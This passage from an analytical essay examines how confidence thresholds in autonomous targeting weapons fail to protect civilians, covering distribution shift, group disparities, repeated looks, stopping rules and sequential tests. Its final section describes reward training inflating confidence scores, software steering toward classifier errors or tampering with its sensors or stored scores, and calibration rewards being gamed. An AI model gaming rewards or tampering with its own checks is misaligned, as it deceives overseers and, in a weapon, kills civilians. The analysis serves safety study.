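Shift may make a detector's scores too high or too low, and the direction may differ between classes and between large and small objects, according to the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026). *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which a detector trained on one set of street scenes and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects. A weapon that fails in this way attacks fewer people, but it could also fail to detect a family standing beside a lawful target.

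Research on aerial and satellite images is at an earlier stage. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests the calibration of models for these images under simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five strengths. These would all affect an armed drone, but the paper describes its simulations as approximations of real conditions. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) renders the same scenes in different seasons and weather to test software that detects drones. Because the camera and flight path stay the same, testers can tell how much of any loss in performance comes from snow, for example. An infrared camera would need separate tests, since a person who stands out against cold ground may be hard to see when the ground is as warm as he is.

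These studies show that calibration often fails when images change. None of them tested a classifier on telling lawful targets from civilians, so the failure could be smaller or much larger in a weapon than in a car.

### Errors that fall on one group

Calibration can also be good on average but bad for a particular group of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. It used five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. In one dataset of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may be untreated.

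Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five sets, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained much less. On a set of sentence pairs, raising the threshold until the classifier answered only half of the cases increased that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

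This happens because a higher threshold removes the least confident answers first. If the classifier relies on a misleading clue, its mistakes about one group are among its most confident answers, so they remain when the threshold rises.

The invented figures below illustrate this for a weapon trained mostly on footage from the coast. It is now used across a whole province, including highlands where herders carry rifles to protect their animals.

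| | Score 0.95 or more | Lawful targets | Score 0.99 or more | Lawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 900 people | 880 (98%) | 600 people | 597 (99.5%) |
| Highlands | 100 people | 70 (70%) | 50 people | 32 (64%) |
| Province | 1,000 people | 950 (95%) | 650 people | 629 (97%) |

At a threshold of 0.95, the weapon meets its standard for the province as a whole, although 30 of the 100 highlanders it attacks are not lawful targets. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduces the number of highlanders wrongly attacked from 30 to 18. But a highlander it attacks is now more likely to be a civilian, even though the figure for the whole province has improved.

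Jones and colleagues found that a different training method, designed to produce similar accuracy in every group, largely avoided the problem. The method requires engineers to label the groups during training, so they would have to know beforehand that highland herders were a group worth labelling, and have enough footage of them.

### Correcting the scores

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate the classifier in the new conditions, which does not take many cases. If testers examined 50 people with a score of 0.95 and found that only 40 were lawful targets, they could be fairly sure that something had changed, because a calibrated classifier would do that badly less than once in 5,000 such samples. But they would need reliable knowledge of who those 50 people were. An army seldom has that for people in enemy territory, and if its records count dead bystanders as fighters, recalibrating against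 them will make the scores worse.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* says that recalibrating a network without labelled data from the new conditions is difficult, because temperature scaling and related methods assume such data is available. Some researchers instead train networks to stay calibrated without any data from the new conditions. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) filters out fine detail in the training images so that the network relies less on patterns that change easily. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a lower ECE than most rival methods at every strength of distortion, in its authors' own tests on CIFAR images. These methods reduce calibration error under the shifts researchers have tried, but they are not guaranteed to do so under others.

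Even successful recalibration corrects only the scores. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a test on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the detector's confidence scores, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects. If a weapon's scores were well calibrated in fog, few people's scores would reach τ. That is the right outcome for civilians, but commanders would have to accept a weapon that often did nothing.

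Ensembles did best overall in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues. They work because networks trained separately tend to agree about familiar images and disagree about unfamiliar ones. If five networks score a man at 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.70 and 0.60, the average is 0.84 and the weapon does not fire, although three of the five scores would each have permitted an attack. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, but running five takes five times the computation of running one, which is a burden on a small drone. Their agreement may also mean little, because they all learn from the same footage and may all mistake a padded coat for body armour.

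### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, offers a stronger guarantee, one that doesn't depend on the classifier being calibrated or even good. In one version for a weapon, testers would score 999 civilians, rank the scores from lowest to highest, and set the cut-off for attack at the 990th, leaving nine scores above it. When the weapon meets another civilian, that person's score is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 places in the ranking, and ten of those places are above the cut-off. The chance that the weapon attacks this civilian is therefore 1%.

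The argument assumes that the outcomes are "equally likely", which is true only if the new civilian and the 999 in the test are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would not make the data less probable. If testers scored the 999 in summer and the new civilian is wearing a winter coat, they are not exchangeable and the 1% no longer holds. A deliberate disguise or a new habit also breaks the assumption.

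Statisticians have extended the method to some kinds of shift. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed that the guarantee still holds if testers give more weight to the test cases that resemble the new conditions. Testers must know how much more or less common each kind of case has become, and people or objects that look the same must be as likely to be civilian as before. An army might estimate the change in frequency from recent footage, but it can't assume that likelihood is unchanged when the enemy is trying to make appearances misleading.

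Where the assumption does hold, the guarantee limits only the share of civilians attacked, so, like the cap described earlier, it fails in a crowded market. It is also an average over all civilians, so the share could be 0.5% for people from the coast and far higher for highlanders unless testers set a separate cut-off for each group.

### Detecting a shift and holding fire

Since no correction works everywhere, a more cautious design adds a shift detector to help recognise when the scores have become unreliable. The detector compares incoming images with the training data, and if they differ too much, the weapon holds fire whatever the score. This fits the presumption well, because not knowing whether the software works is itself a reason for doubt.

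Such detectors detect some changes better than others. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) examines software that marks which parts of an image belong to an object. Under heavy noise and blur, the overlap between its markings and the correct ones fell from 0.764 to 0.186, which is close to useless. A measure of how well its uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones fell only from 0.765 to 0.655, where 0.5 is chance. The uncertainty still gave some indication of where the software was wrong, but setting aside the uncertain parts removed only a limited share of the error. The paper recommends checking a small labelled sample during use, but a weapon over enemy territory has no such sample.

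A detector that compares whole batches of images is more sensitive, because a small change in the average becomes clear after a few hundred images, but by then the weapon may already have attacked people. A detector that judges one image at a time can act immediately, but it has the same difficulty with closely related images that Hein and colleagues found.

Changes in what the images mean are even harder to detect. If village guards begin to carry the same rifles as the fighters, every image will still resemble something in the training data. A detector would find nothing unusual, and only someone who knows about the guards could tell the operators to stop using the weapon there.

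Detectors also raise false alarms. If clouds and dusk keep grounding a weapon, its crew will be tempted to relax the detector's limit, which would reduce civilians' protection just as surely as lowering τ.

### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent cases in which it would have attacked. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

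A threshold of 0.95 allows a higher error rate, and 59 cases without an error would be enough to support a rate below 5%. But a weapon that attacks people scored at exactly 0.95 should make about three errors in 59 cases, and with three errors testers could not rule out a true rate of 12%. They would need many more cases to show that the rate was close to 5%.

The cases must be independent. Three hundred frames of one man crossing a road count as one case, and 300 men filmed on one afternoon are not fully independent because they share the same light and perhaps similar clothing. The result also applies only to conditions like those tested. Four seasons, day and night, three styles of dress and five kinds of terrain make 120 combinations. At 300 cases each, a full test needs 36,000 people who score above the threshold and whose true status the testers know.

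Testers could reduce the cost of testing by pooling similar conditions and using rendered images such as those in *Beyond Clear Skies*. Volunteers can play fighters and farmers, though they may not move like people who are afraid. Testers must repeat at least part of the test whenever the classifier is retrained. No test can include a disguise the enemy has not yet invented, so a clean record is evidence about how people behaved in the past as much as about the weapon.

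### Evidence from Project Maven

Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Project Maven's recognition software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Computer vision has improved considerably since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what Maven can do now, but the drop in snow is still a useful example of shift outside a laboratory. However, tanks are easier to define than lawful targets, and the figures do not measure how often the software labelled something else as a tank.

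Evidence about harm is harder to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examines Somalia, where American special forces received Maven's software in December 2017. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The investigation reports that civilian harm increased after the software arrived. A companion article in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), says there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

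The increase does not show that Maven caused the harm. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty for strikes there. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, writes that the new rules also let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes and lowered the required certainty about civilian casualties. People had therefore lowered their own threshold before the software could have any effect. The number of strikes that used Maven is still secret, so it is difficult to separate the two explanations.

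Neither the recognition rates nor the Somalia investigation tests a confidence threshold, because people decided whom to attack. An incident Shabibi describes shows how far that decision can go beyond what the software detected. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the men in it were civilians, which a high score for "vehicle" could not have shown.

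## How searching for targets weakens a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold τ can protect civilians less than people would expect from its value, even if the classifier never changes and people look exactly as they did in testing. A weapon that searches for targets affects which people it scores, how often it scores them and when it stops looking, and each of these can result in more civilians scoring above τ.

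### The highest score in a group

Anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, as Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one is likely to be too high. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest example, in which all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by 1.54 with ten.

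Suppose a drone watches ten men on a road, and a perfect analysis of its footage would give each of them an 80% chance of being a lawful target. The software estimates the logarithm of the odds, which is 1.39 for a probability of 0.80, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.39 + 1.54 = 2.93, which corresponds to a score of about 0.95. If the threshold τ is 0.95, a man examined alone would reach it about 6% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the ten reaches it is about 46%, even though any man who does is still only 80% likely to be a lawful target.

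The software's estimates here are unbiased but not calibrated. If they were calibrated, a score of 0.95 would stay accurate no matter how many lower scores the weapon passed over to find it. The curse is therefore another reason to check calibration among the top scores, in the kind of crowd the weapon will search.

The overestimate is smaller when one option really is better than the others, because its estimate is then more likely to be the highest. But it shrinks slowly. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate is still 0.54 standard deviations, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the 0.22 in their original article. Shared errors also reduce it. If haze raises all ten scores equally, all ten are too high, but picking the highest adds no further error.

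Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate sceptically by combining it with a prior estimate. Suppose the men's true log odds vary around 1.39 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as that of the software's errors. The correction then moves each estimate halfway back towards 1.39. A raw score of 0.95 becomes roughly 0.9, and a man needs a raw score of about 0.99 to reach the threshold, so the weapon misses more fighters. Ben-Haim asks where the prior is supposed to come from, which for a weapon is again the problem of the unknown base rate.

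Even without any ranking, a longer search gives a weapon more chances to mistake a false target for a real one. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, modelled a munition for the US Air Force that flies over an area once and attacks the first object its sensor reports as a target. In one example, there is one real target and the munition passes an average of 25 false ones. At the threshold that gives the best chance of hitting the real target, the sensor mistakes only about 2.5% of false targets for real ones. Yet the munition attacks a false target on 32% of flights and the real one on 53.5%. Limiting attacks on false targets to 20% of flights reduces attacks on the real one to 48.3%.

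Kish and colleagues also let the threshold vary during the flight. Without a limit on false attacks, the best schedule lowered it steadily, until near the end the munition attacked anything it encountered. They call this a "go for broke" tactic, and it makes sense in the model because an unused munition has no value after the flight and the only penalty for attacking a false target is losing the munition. The gain over a constant threshold was at most 3.4%. The model concerns objects, but applying it to people would produce the same schedule unless the designer added a penalty for killing civilians.

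### Looking at the same person again

Suppose a town has 1,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters, and τ is 0.9. On each look, the classifier flags 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians. After one look at everyone, it has flagged 90 fighters and nine civilians. A flagged person is therefore a fighter with probability 0.91, which is above τ, so the weapon attacks.

If the weapon looks at each person up to 20 times and attacks at the first flag, a civilian escapes only if all 20 looks are negative. If the looks are independent, the chance of that is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The weapon attacks the other 18% of civilians, or 164 people. It also finds practically all of the fighters, but only 38% of the people it attacks are fighters. The software still gives each person it flags a 0.91 probability of being a fighter, because it calculates that figure from the flagged look alone.

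Neighbouring video frames tend to share errors, just as the two cameras both misidentified a shovel as a rifle, so real looks are not independent. If every frame gave the same result, 20 looks would produce no more false alarms than one. Twenty frames in four bursts of nearly identical images would amount to about four independent looks, with a false-alarm rate of 3.9%.

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) measured how consistently classifiers label neighbouring video frames. They collected 3,139 sets of frames, typically about 20 to a set, which human reviewers had confirmed looked alike. They counted a classifier as right only if it labelled every frame in a set correctly. This lowered accuracy by a median of 16 percentage points on one collection and 10 on the other. One network's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 65.7%. It would have fallen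 to about 1% if the network's errors had been independent, so the errors were strongly correlated across frames, but a fraction of a second was still enough to change some answers. These networks are old, and they were labelling everyday objects and animals.

A drone that circles for an hour sees a man from new angles and in different light, so its looks are more independent than neighbouring frames. This complicates the earlier argument that a weapon with time to spare should look again. Looking again protects civilians only if the weapon combines the results of all its looks. In the town, a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 90, and a look without a flag multiplies them by about 0.1. If the looks are independent, one flag in three looks multiplies the odds by 90 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.9, so the man is slightly less likely to be a fighter than before the first look.

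### Stopping as soon as the score is high enough

A weapon that combines all its evidence correctly can still choose which evidence to gather. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this kind of choice using the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without an investigation she acquits everyone.

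An investigation that always established the truth would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor can get 60 with a less informative investigation, which incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 defendants is 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts them all. The prosecutor reports every result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation. She decides 70 cases correctly, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones, which is no better than if she had acquitted everyone.

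In a weapon, the software that controls the search corresponds to the prosecutor and the threshold to the judge. Suppose a high pass over the town shows 111 people holding long objects, of whom 100 are the fighters with rifles and 11 are civilians with tools. A low pass would distinguish the rifles from the tools. If the weapon makes both passes, it attacks the 100 fighters and no civilians. After the high pass alone, each of the 111 people is a fighter with probability 100/111, or 0.901. That is above τ, so a weapon that attacks as soon as the threshold allows will attack all of them, including the 11 civilians, even though the score is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

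A threshold of 0.9 treats a wrongful strike on a civilian as nine times as bad as a correct strike is good. With that weighting, the two-pass search gains 100 units, while the one-pass search gains only 100 − 11 × 9 = 1, so its operators, like the judge, gain almost nothing from the evidence.

If the designers reward only fighters killed, and looking uses no resources, the two searches are equally good. Stopping early does better if they reward attacks, or if the low pass uses fuel the weapon could use to find more people. An ordinary instruction to attack once the score reaches τ is enough to produce the result, even if nobody intends it. Training could also change the scores, but the 11 civilians die even if it does not.

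There is a limit to what a weapon can achieve in this way. Let *b* be the base rate and *q* the share of the population the weapon attacks. If everyone it attacks has a true probability of at least τ, then lawful targets whom it attacks make up at least τ*q* of the population. They cannot make up more than *b*, so

*q* ≤ *b*/τ.

In the town this is 0.1/0.9, or 111 people in 1,000. The share of the population wrongly attacked is at most *b*(1 − τ)/τ.

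| τ | Most people the weapon can attack | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 125 | 25 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 105 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 1 |

A higher threshold therefore protects people from this kind of search, but the limit rises with the base rate. Where *b* is at least τ, as in the evacuated street, the limit allows the weapon to attack everyone.

The limit holds only if the probability accounts for all the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot conceal or distort a result. The weapon that attacked at the first flag broke this assumption by ignoring its earlier looks, and it attacked 164 civilians instead of 11. The software must also account for viewpoint, since a long object seen from high up is weaker evidence of a rifle than one seen from nearby.

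The software must also assume the right base rate. To reach 0.9 from a base rate of 10%, the evidence must raise the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. If only 20 of the 1,000 people are fighters but the software still assumes 10%, it will attack whenever the evidence raises the odds by at least that factor, and up to one civilian in 81 can meet that test. The weapon could then attack 20 fighters and 12 civilians, so the true probability that a person it attacks is a fighter would be about 0.63.

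Statisticians have long disagreed about whether it matters how an investigator decides when to stop collecting data. In a discussion recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, Peter Armitage accepted that Bayesian probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but he did not consider this an advantage. He thought that if an investigator deliberately stopped once the data had moved far enough from his hypothesis, anyone who did not know this would be misled. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, adds that a common Bayesian measure of evidence is unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions. Both sides have a point in the case of the town, where the 111 people really are 90% likely to be fighters, but the stopping rule determines whether a civilian with a hoe is killed.

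### Fixing the evidence in advance

The simplest remedy is for operators to choose before launch how many looks the weapon takes, and from which heights and angles, and to let it compare the score with τ only after the last look. A component that the search software cannot alter could enforce this rule. The table compares several such rules with attacking at the first flag, for the town of 1,000 people, assuming independent looks.

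| Rule | Fighters attacked | Civilians attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One look, attack if flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Up to 20 looks, attack at the first flag | 100 | 164 |
| Two looks, attack if both are flagged | 81 | 0.1 |
| Three looks, attack if at least two are flagged | 97 | 0.3 |

The last rule appears to have almost no drawback, since it misses only three fighters. But if the three looks were perfectly correlated, it would do no better than one look and would attack 90 fighters and nine civilians. This is a reason to specify different angles as well as the number of looks. Fighters may also reach cover before the third look. If a fifth of them do, the weapon attacks 78 instead of 97. A fighter who is about to fire may not leave time for a second look.

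### Tests that allow early stopping

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a more flexible method during the Second World War. His sequential test multiplies the ratios from successive looks until the product is high enough to attack or low enough to let the person go. Operators set these two limits by choosing the error rates they will accept. If they accept attacking 0.1% of civilians and missing 10% of fighters, the upper limit is approximately 0.9/0.001 = 900 and the lower is approximately 0.1/0.999, or 0.1. In the town, a weapon using this test would attack about 90 fighters and one civilian. That is ten fewer fighters and ten fewer civilians than the weapon that stopped after the high pass.

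A factor of 900 raises the probability in the town from 0.1 to 0.99, so the test is stricter than a τ of 0.9. The test lets the weapon stop looking early when the evidence is clear, and on average it needs fewer looks than a fixed protocol with the same error rates. Its basic form assumes that the looks are independent.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys anytime-valid inference, which gives a guarantee that holds no matter when or why the investigator stops. The method measures evidence as a gambler's winnings. The software starts with a stake of 1 and, at each look, bets that the person is a fighter, at odds that would be fair if he were a civilian. If he is a civilian, the chance that the stake ever reaches *c* is at most 1/*c*, a result that *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives as Ville's inequality.

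The weapon must therefore hold fire until the stake reaches 1,000 to keep a civilian's risk below 0.1%, no matter how often it looks or when it stops. The same inequality explains the 11 civilians in the town, because a weapon that attacks at a factor of 81 can attack at most 900/81, or about 11, civilians.

The guarantee holds at any base rate, but only if the odds of each bet are fair. To set fair odds, engineers must know how often civilians produce a particular image, given the earlier images and the viewpoint the weapon has chosen. If the software counts two copies of one frame as independent looks, a single mistake raises the stake to 90 × 90 = 8,100, and the weapon attacks.

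The guarantee also does not ensure that the weapon finds any fighters. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* notes that a valid test can have no power to detect what it tests for. If the drone has fuel for only one look at each person, the stake never exceeds 90, so the drone misses all 100 fighters. With two looks, it attacks the 81 fighters it flags twice.

### When the search changes the data

All these methods depend on knowledge of how civilians appear to the sensor, but a weapon that goes wherever its classifier predicts targets changes which civilians it encounters. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem in protein engineering in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. Engineers train a model on proteins they have measured, then use it to propose new ones that should be better. The proposed proteins tend to differ from the training data, so a high prediction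 for one may simply be an error. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift because the model's own predictions determine the new cases.

Their method extends weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to cases that resemble the new conditions. Because the design procedure depends on the training data, the method recalculates the weights leaving out each case in turn. It produces a set of plausible values that contains the true one at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The sets tend to grow as the proposals move further from the training data.

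For a weapon with two labels, the set might contain only "lawful target", or it might also contain "civilian", in which case the weapon should hold fire. The method would often include both labels when the search took the weapon to places unlike those in its training, so the weapon would miss many lawful targets there.

The correction suits protein design better than targeting. A protein engineer knows the procedure that produces the designs and can run it thousands of times to see what it selects. Operators know their weapon's search rules, but the people it encounters also depend on where families have fled and where the enemy has moved. Fannjiang and colleagues also assume, as the earlier version does, that the relation between a case and its label stays the same. That is reasonable for proteins, but fighters who learn how a weapon searches can start carrying hoes to look like farmers,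 which makes a hoe weaker evidence that someone is a civilian.

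## Whether mission reward teaches a system to inflate its confidence

So far, the weapon's search has changed only whom it scores, but training can also change the scores themselves. Suppose engineers train the software by trial and error to increase a mission reward that the weapon earns only when a score reaches τ. Training may then cause confidence inflation, meaning that scores rise without any better evidence.

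Mission reward could lead to inflated confidence in four ways. Training could change the classifier itself. It could instead change only the policy, the part of the software that decides where to fly and what to look at, so that the weapon seeks out situations in which the classifier errs. An army could retrain the classifier on field records that list dead civilians as fighters. Or the software could interfere with its own sensors or with the stored confidence score.

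### When a higher score pays

Suppose the software earns B for attacking a lawful target, loses H for attacking a civilian and earns nothing for holding fire. The people who run the training learn of a civilian's death only with probability *d*. Otherwise they record neither a gain nor a loss. If a man is a lawful target with probability *p*, the expected reward for attacking him is

*p*B − (1 − *p*)*d*H.

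This is positive when

*p* > *d*H/(B + *d*H),

which is the earlier formula for τ with *d*H in place of H. If H is 19B and *d* is 0.2, then *d*H is 3.8B and the break-even probability is 3.8/4.8, or 0.79. With τ at 0.95, an accurate classifier makes the weapon spare everyone between 0.79 and 0.95, although attacking them would increase its reward. Software that scored them all at 0.95 would earn more.

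| Share of civilian deaths counted (*d*) | Break-even probability | Whose scores it pays to raise when τ is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Nobody's |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | People between 0.90 and 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | People between 0.79 and 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | People between 0.66 and 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | Everyone below 0.95 |

In another invented example, 100 people are lawful targets with probability 0.80, 100 with probability 0.85 and 100 with probability 0.90. If their scores all rise to 0.95, the weapon attacks all 300, of whom 255 are fighters and 45 are civilians. With *d* at 0.2, the trainers count nine of the civilians and record a reward of 255B − 9 × 19B = 84B. Counting all 45 would have given a loss of 600B.

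A *d* of 0.2 may be too high. If the trainers recognised civilian deaths as rarely as the coalition did in the Iraqi strikes that Khan and Gopal investigated, *d* would be about 1/31 and the break-even probability would be 0.38.

Counting every death removes the pressure to distort confidence scores only if the reward and the threshold τ weigh a civilian's death against a missed target in the same ratio. If operators raise τ to 0.99 near a market while the reward still treats a civilian's death as 19 times as bad as a missed target, the system can expect more reward if it raises the scores of people between 0.95 and 0.99. If τ is 0.95 and the reward treats a civilian's death as 99 times as bad, the system can expect more reward if it lowers those people's scores.

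### Rewards that favour accurate scores

Language models face a similar choice between answering a question and saying "I don't know." In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above *t*. When *t* is 0.95, the penalty is 0.95/0.05 = 19, the same ratio that gives a τ of 0.95.

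Most tests of language models do not penalize wrong answers. Nine of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. A model does best on these tests by guessing whenever it is unsure. Training that never counted civilian deaths would likewise reward a weapon for attacking when it is unsure.

With the right penalty, a system gains no reward by inflating its scores, but the scores may still be inaccurate. If τ is 0.95 and a man's true probability of being a combatant is 0.96, the system receives the same reward whether it scores him at 0.96 or 0.999. If operators later raised τ to 0.99, they might find that scores above 0.95 meant very little.

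A proper scoring rule gives a system the highest expected reward when its confidence score equals the true probability, whatever that probability is. The best-known example, the Brier score, is a loss equal to the squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a lawful target and 0 for anyone else. For a man who is 80% likely to be a lawful target, a confidence score of 0.80 has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A confidence score of 0.95 has a higher expected loss of 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95², or about 0.18.

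Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, consider a model that states a confidence *c* and is marked at every possible threshold *t*, answering where *t* is below *c* and abstaining elsewhere. They prove that if every threshold has positive weight, the sum of these marks is a reward that the model maximises in expectation by reporting its true probability of being correct. With a weight of 2(1 − *t*), a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a mistake loses *c*². This is the same as giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier loss.

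If a weapon has a single fixed threshold τ, its confidence affects its reward only by being above or below τ, so the reward does not train it to be accurate at other confidence levels.

### When training adjusts the classifier

If the classifier and the policy form one network, mission training can alter both. Trial-and-error training includes some random variation, so a man who would have scored 0.93 will occasionally score above the threshold, and the weapon will attack him. If such attacks earn a positive recorded reward on average, training makes high scores for similar people more likely, and over many rounds the scores drift upwards. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the software having any concept of deception.

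The closest well-studied parallel is the language model, which usually learns first to predict text under a proper scoring rule and is then trained further with rewards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains why the first stage tends to produce calibration. If a model is 70% confident on questions that it gets right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would improve its score, so training is likely to remove the error.

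They tested models of 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They asked each question many times and measured the model's confidence by how often it gave its most common answer. Models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated before reward training, but not reliably so after instruction training with reinforcement learning. Models without reward training also lost calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering, so reward is not the only cause.

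*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an early source, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for the finding that instruction tuning and training on human preferences worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards. Two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model were trained on 20,000 questions, some of which were missing the paragraphs needed to find the answer. One version earned a point for each correct answer. The other earned the same reward minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. The table gives each version's expected calibration error (ECE) on the training task and on six unrelated sets of questions.

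| Version | Accuracy, training task | ECE, training task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on the training task from 0.53 to 0.37. But the model got 37% of the questions wrong, so it would get the same ECE by claiming near certainty about every answer. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The pattern was the same on the other tasks, where it got 46% wrong and had an ECE of 0.46. If a weapon's classifier behaved like this, nearly everyone would score above the threshold τ, however high the operators set it.

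The ordinary reward did not depend on stated confidence, so the experiment shows what happens when training neglects calibration. If a weapon could earn reward only by reaching τ, training would actively favour higher scores. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural result of rewarding whole answers for correctness, and that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. The conflict was mild in the experiment by Damani and colleagues, where adding the calibration term lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

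### Calibration rewards that fail

A badly designed calibration reward can be worse than none. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model using only the Brier loss, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated, so the reward did not favor right answers over wrong ones. When they gave one point for a correct answer but doubled the Brier loss, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scored higher on average than a real attempt whenever the chance of being right was below one half. On one dataset, accuracy was 53% on the easiest questions and 10% on the hardest, compared with 63% and 21% under the ordinary reward.

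*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that training only to reduce calibration error brought that error close to zero but left the model guessing at random, with 25% of its answers correct. A weapon trained this way could get a perfect calibration score by circling a playground and giving every child a zero probability of being a lawful target, which would be harmless but of no use to an army.

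Other researchers weight the reward by the model's own confidence. In one version, described in *ConfClip* (2025), an answer given with confidence *s* gets a reward of *s* if it is right and −*s* if it is wrong. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *s*(2*p* − 1), which is highest at maximum confidence whenever *p* is above 0.5. Software trained on this reward would do best by giving a score of 1 to a man who was 60% likely to be a lawful target. *ConfClip* also describes a collapse towards low confidence. When all of a model's attempts at a hard question are wrong, training may favour the least confident one, and the model can end up always giving wrong answers with low confidence. *ConfClip* limits the size of the rewards to prevent this. A reward for confidence alone would be worse still, because the software could maximise it by scoring everyone at 1.

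Even a proper scoring rule can fail if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random outcomes, using a proper scoring rule as the reward. They compared several algorithms, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

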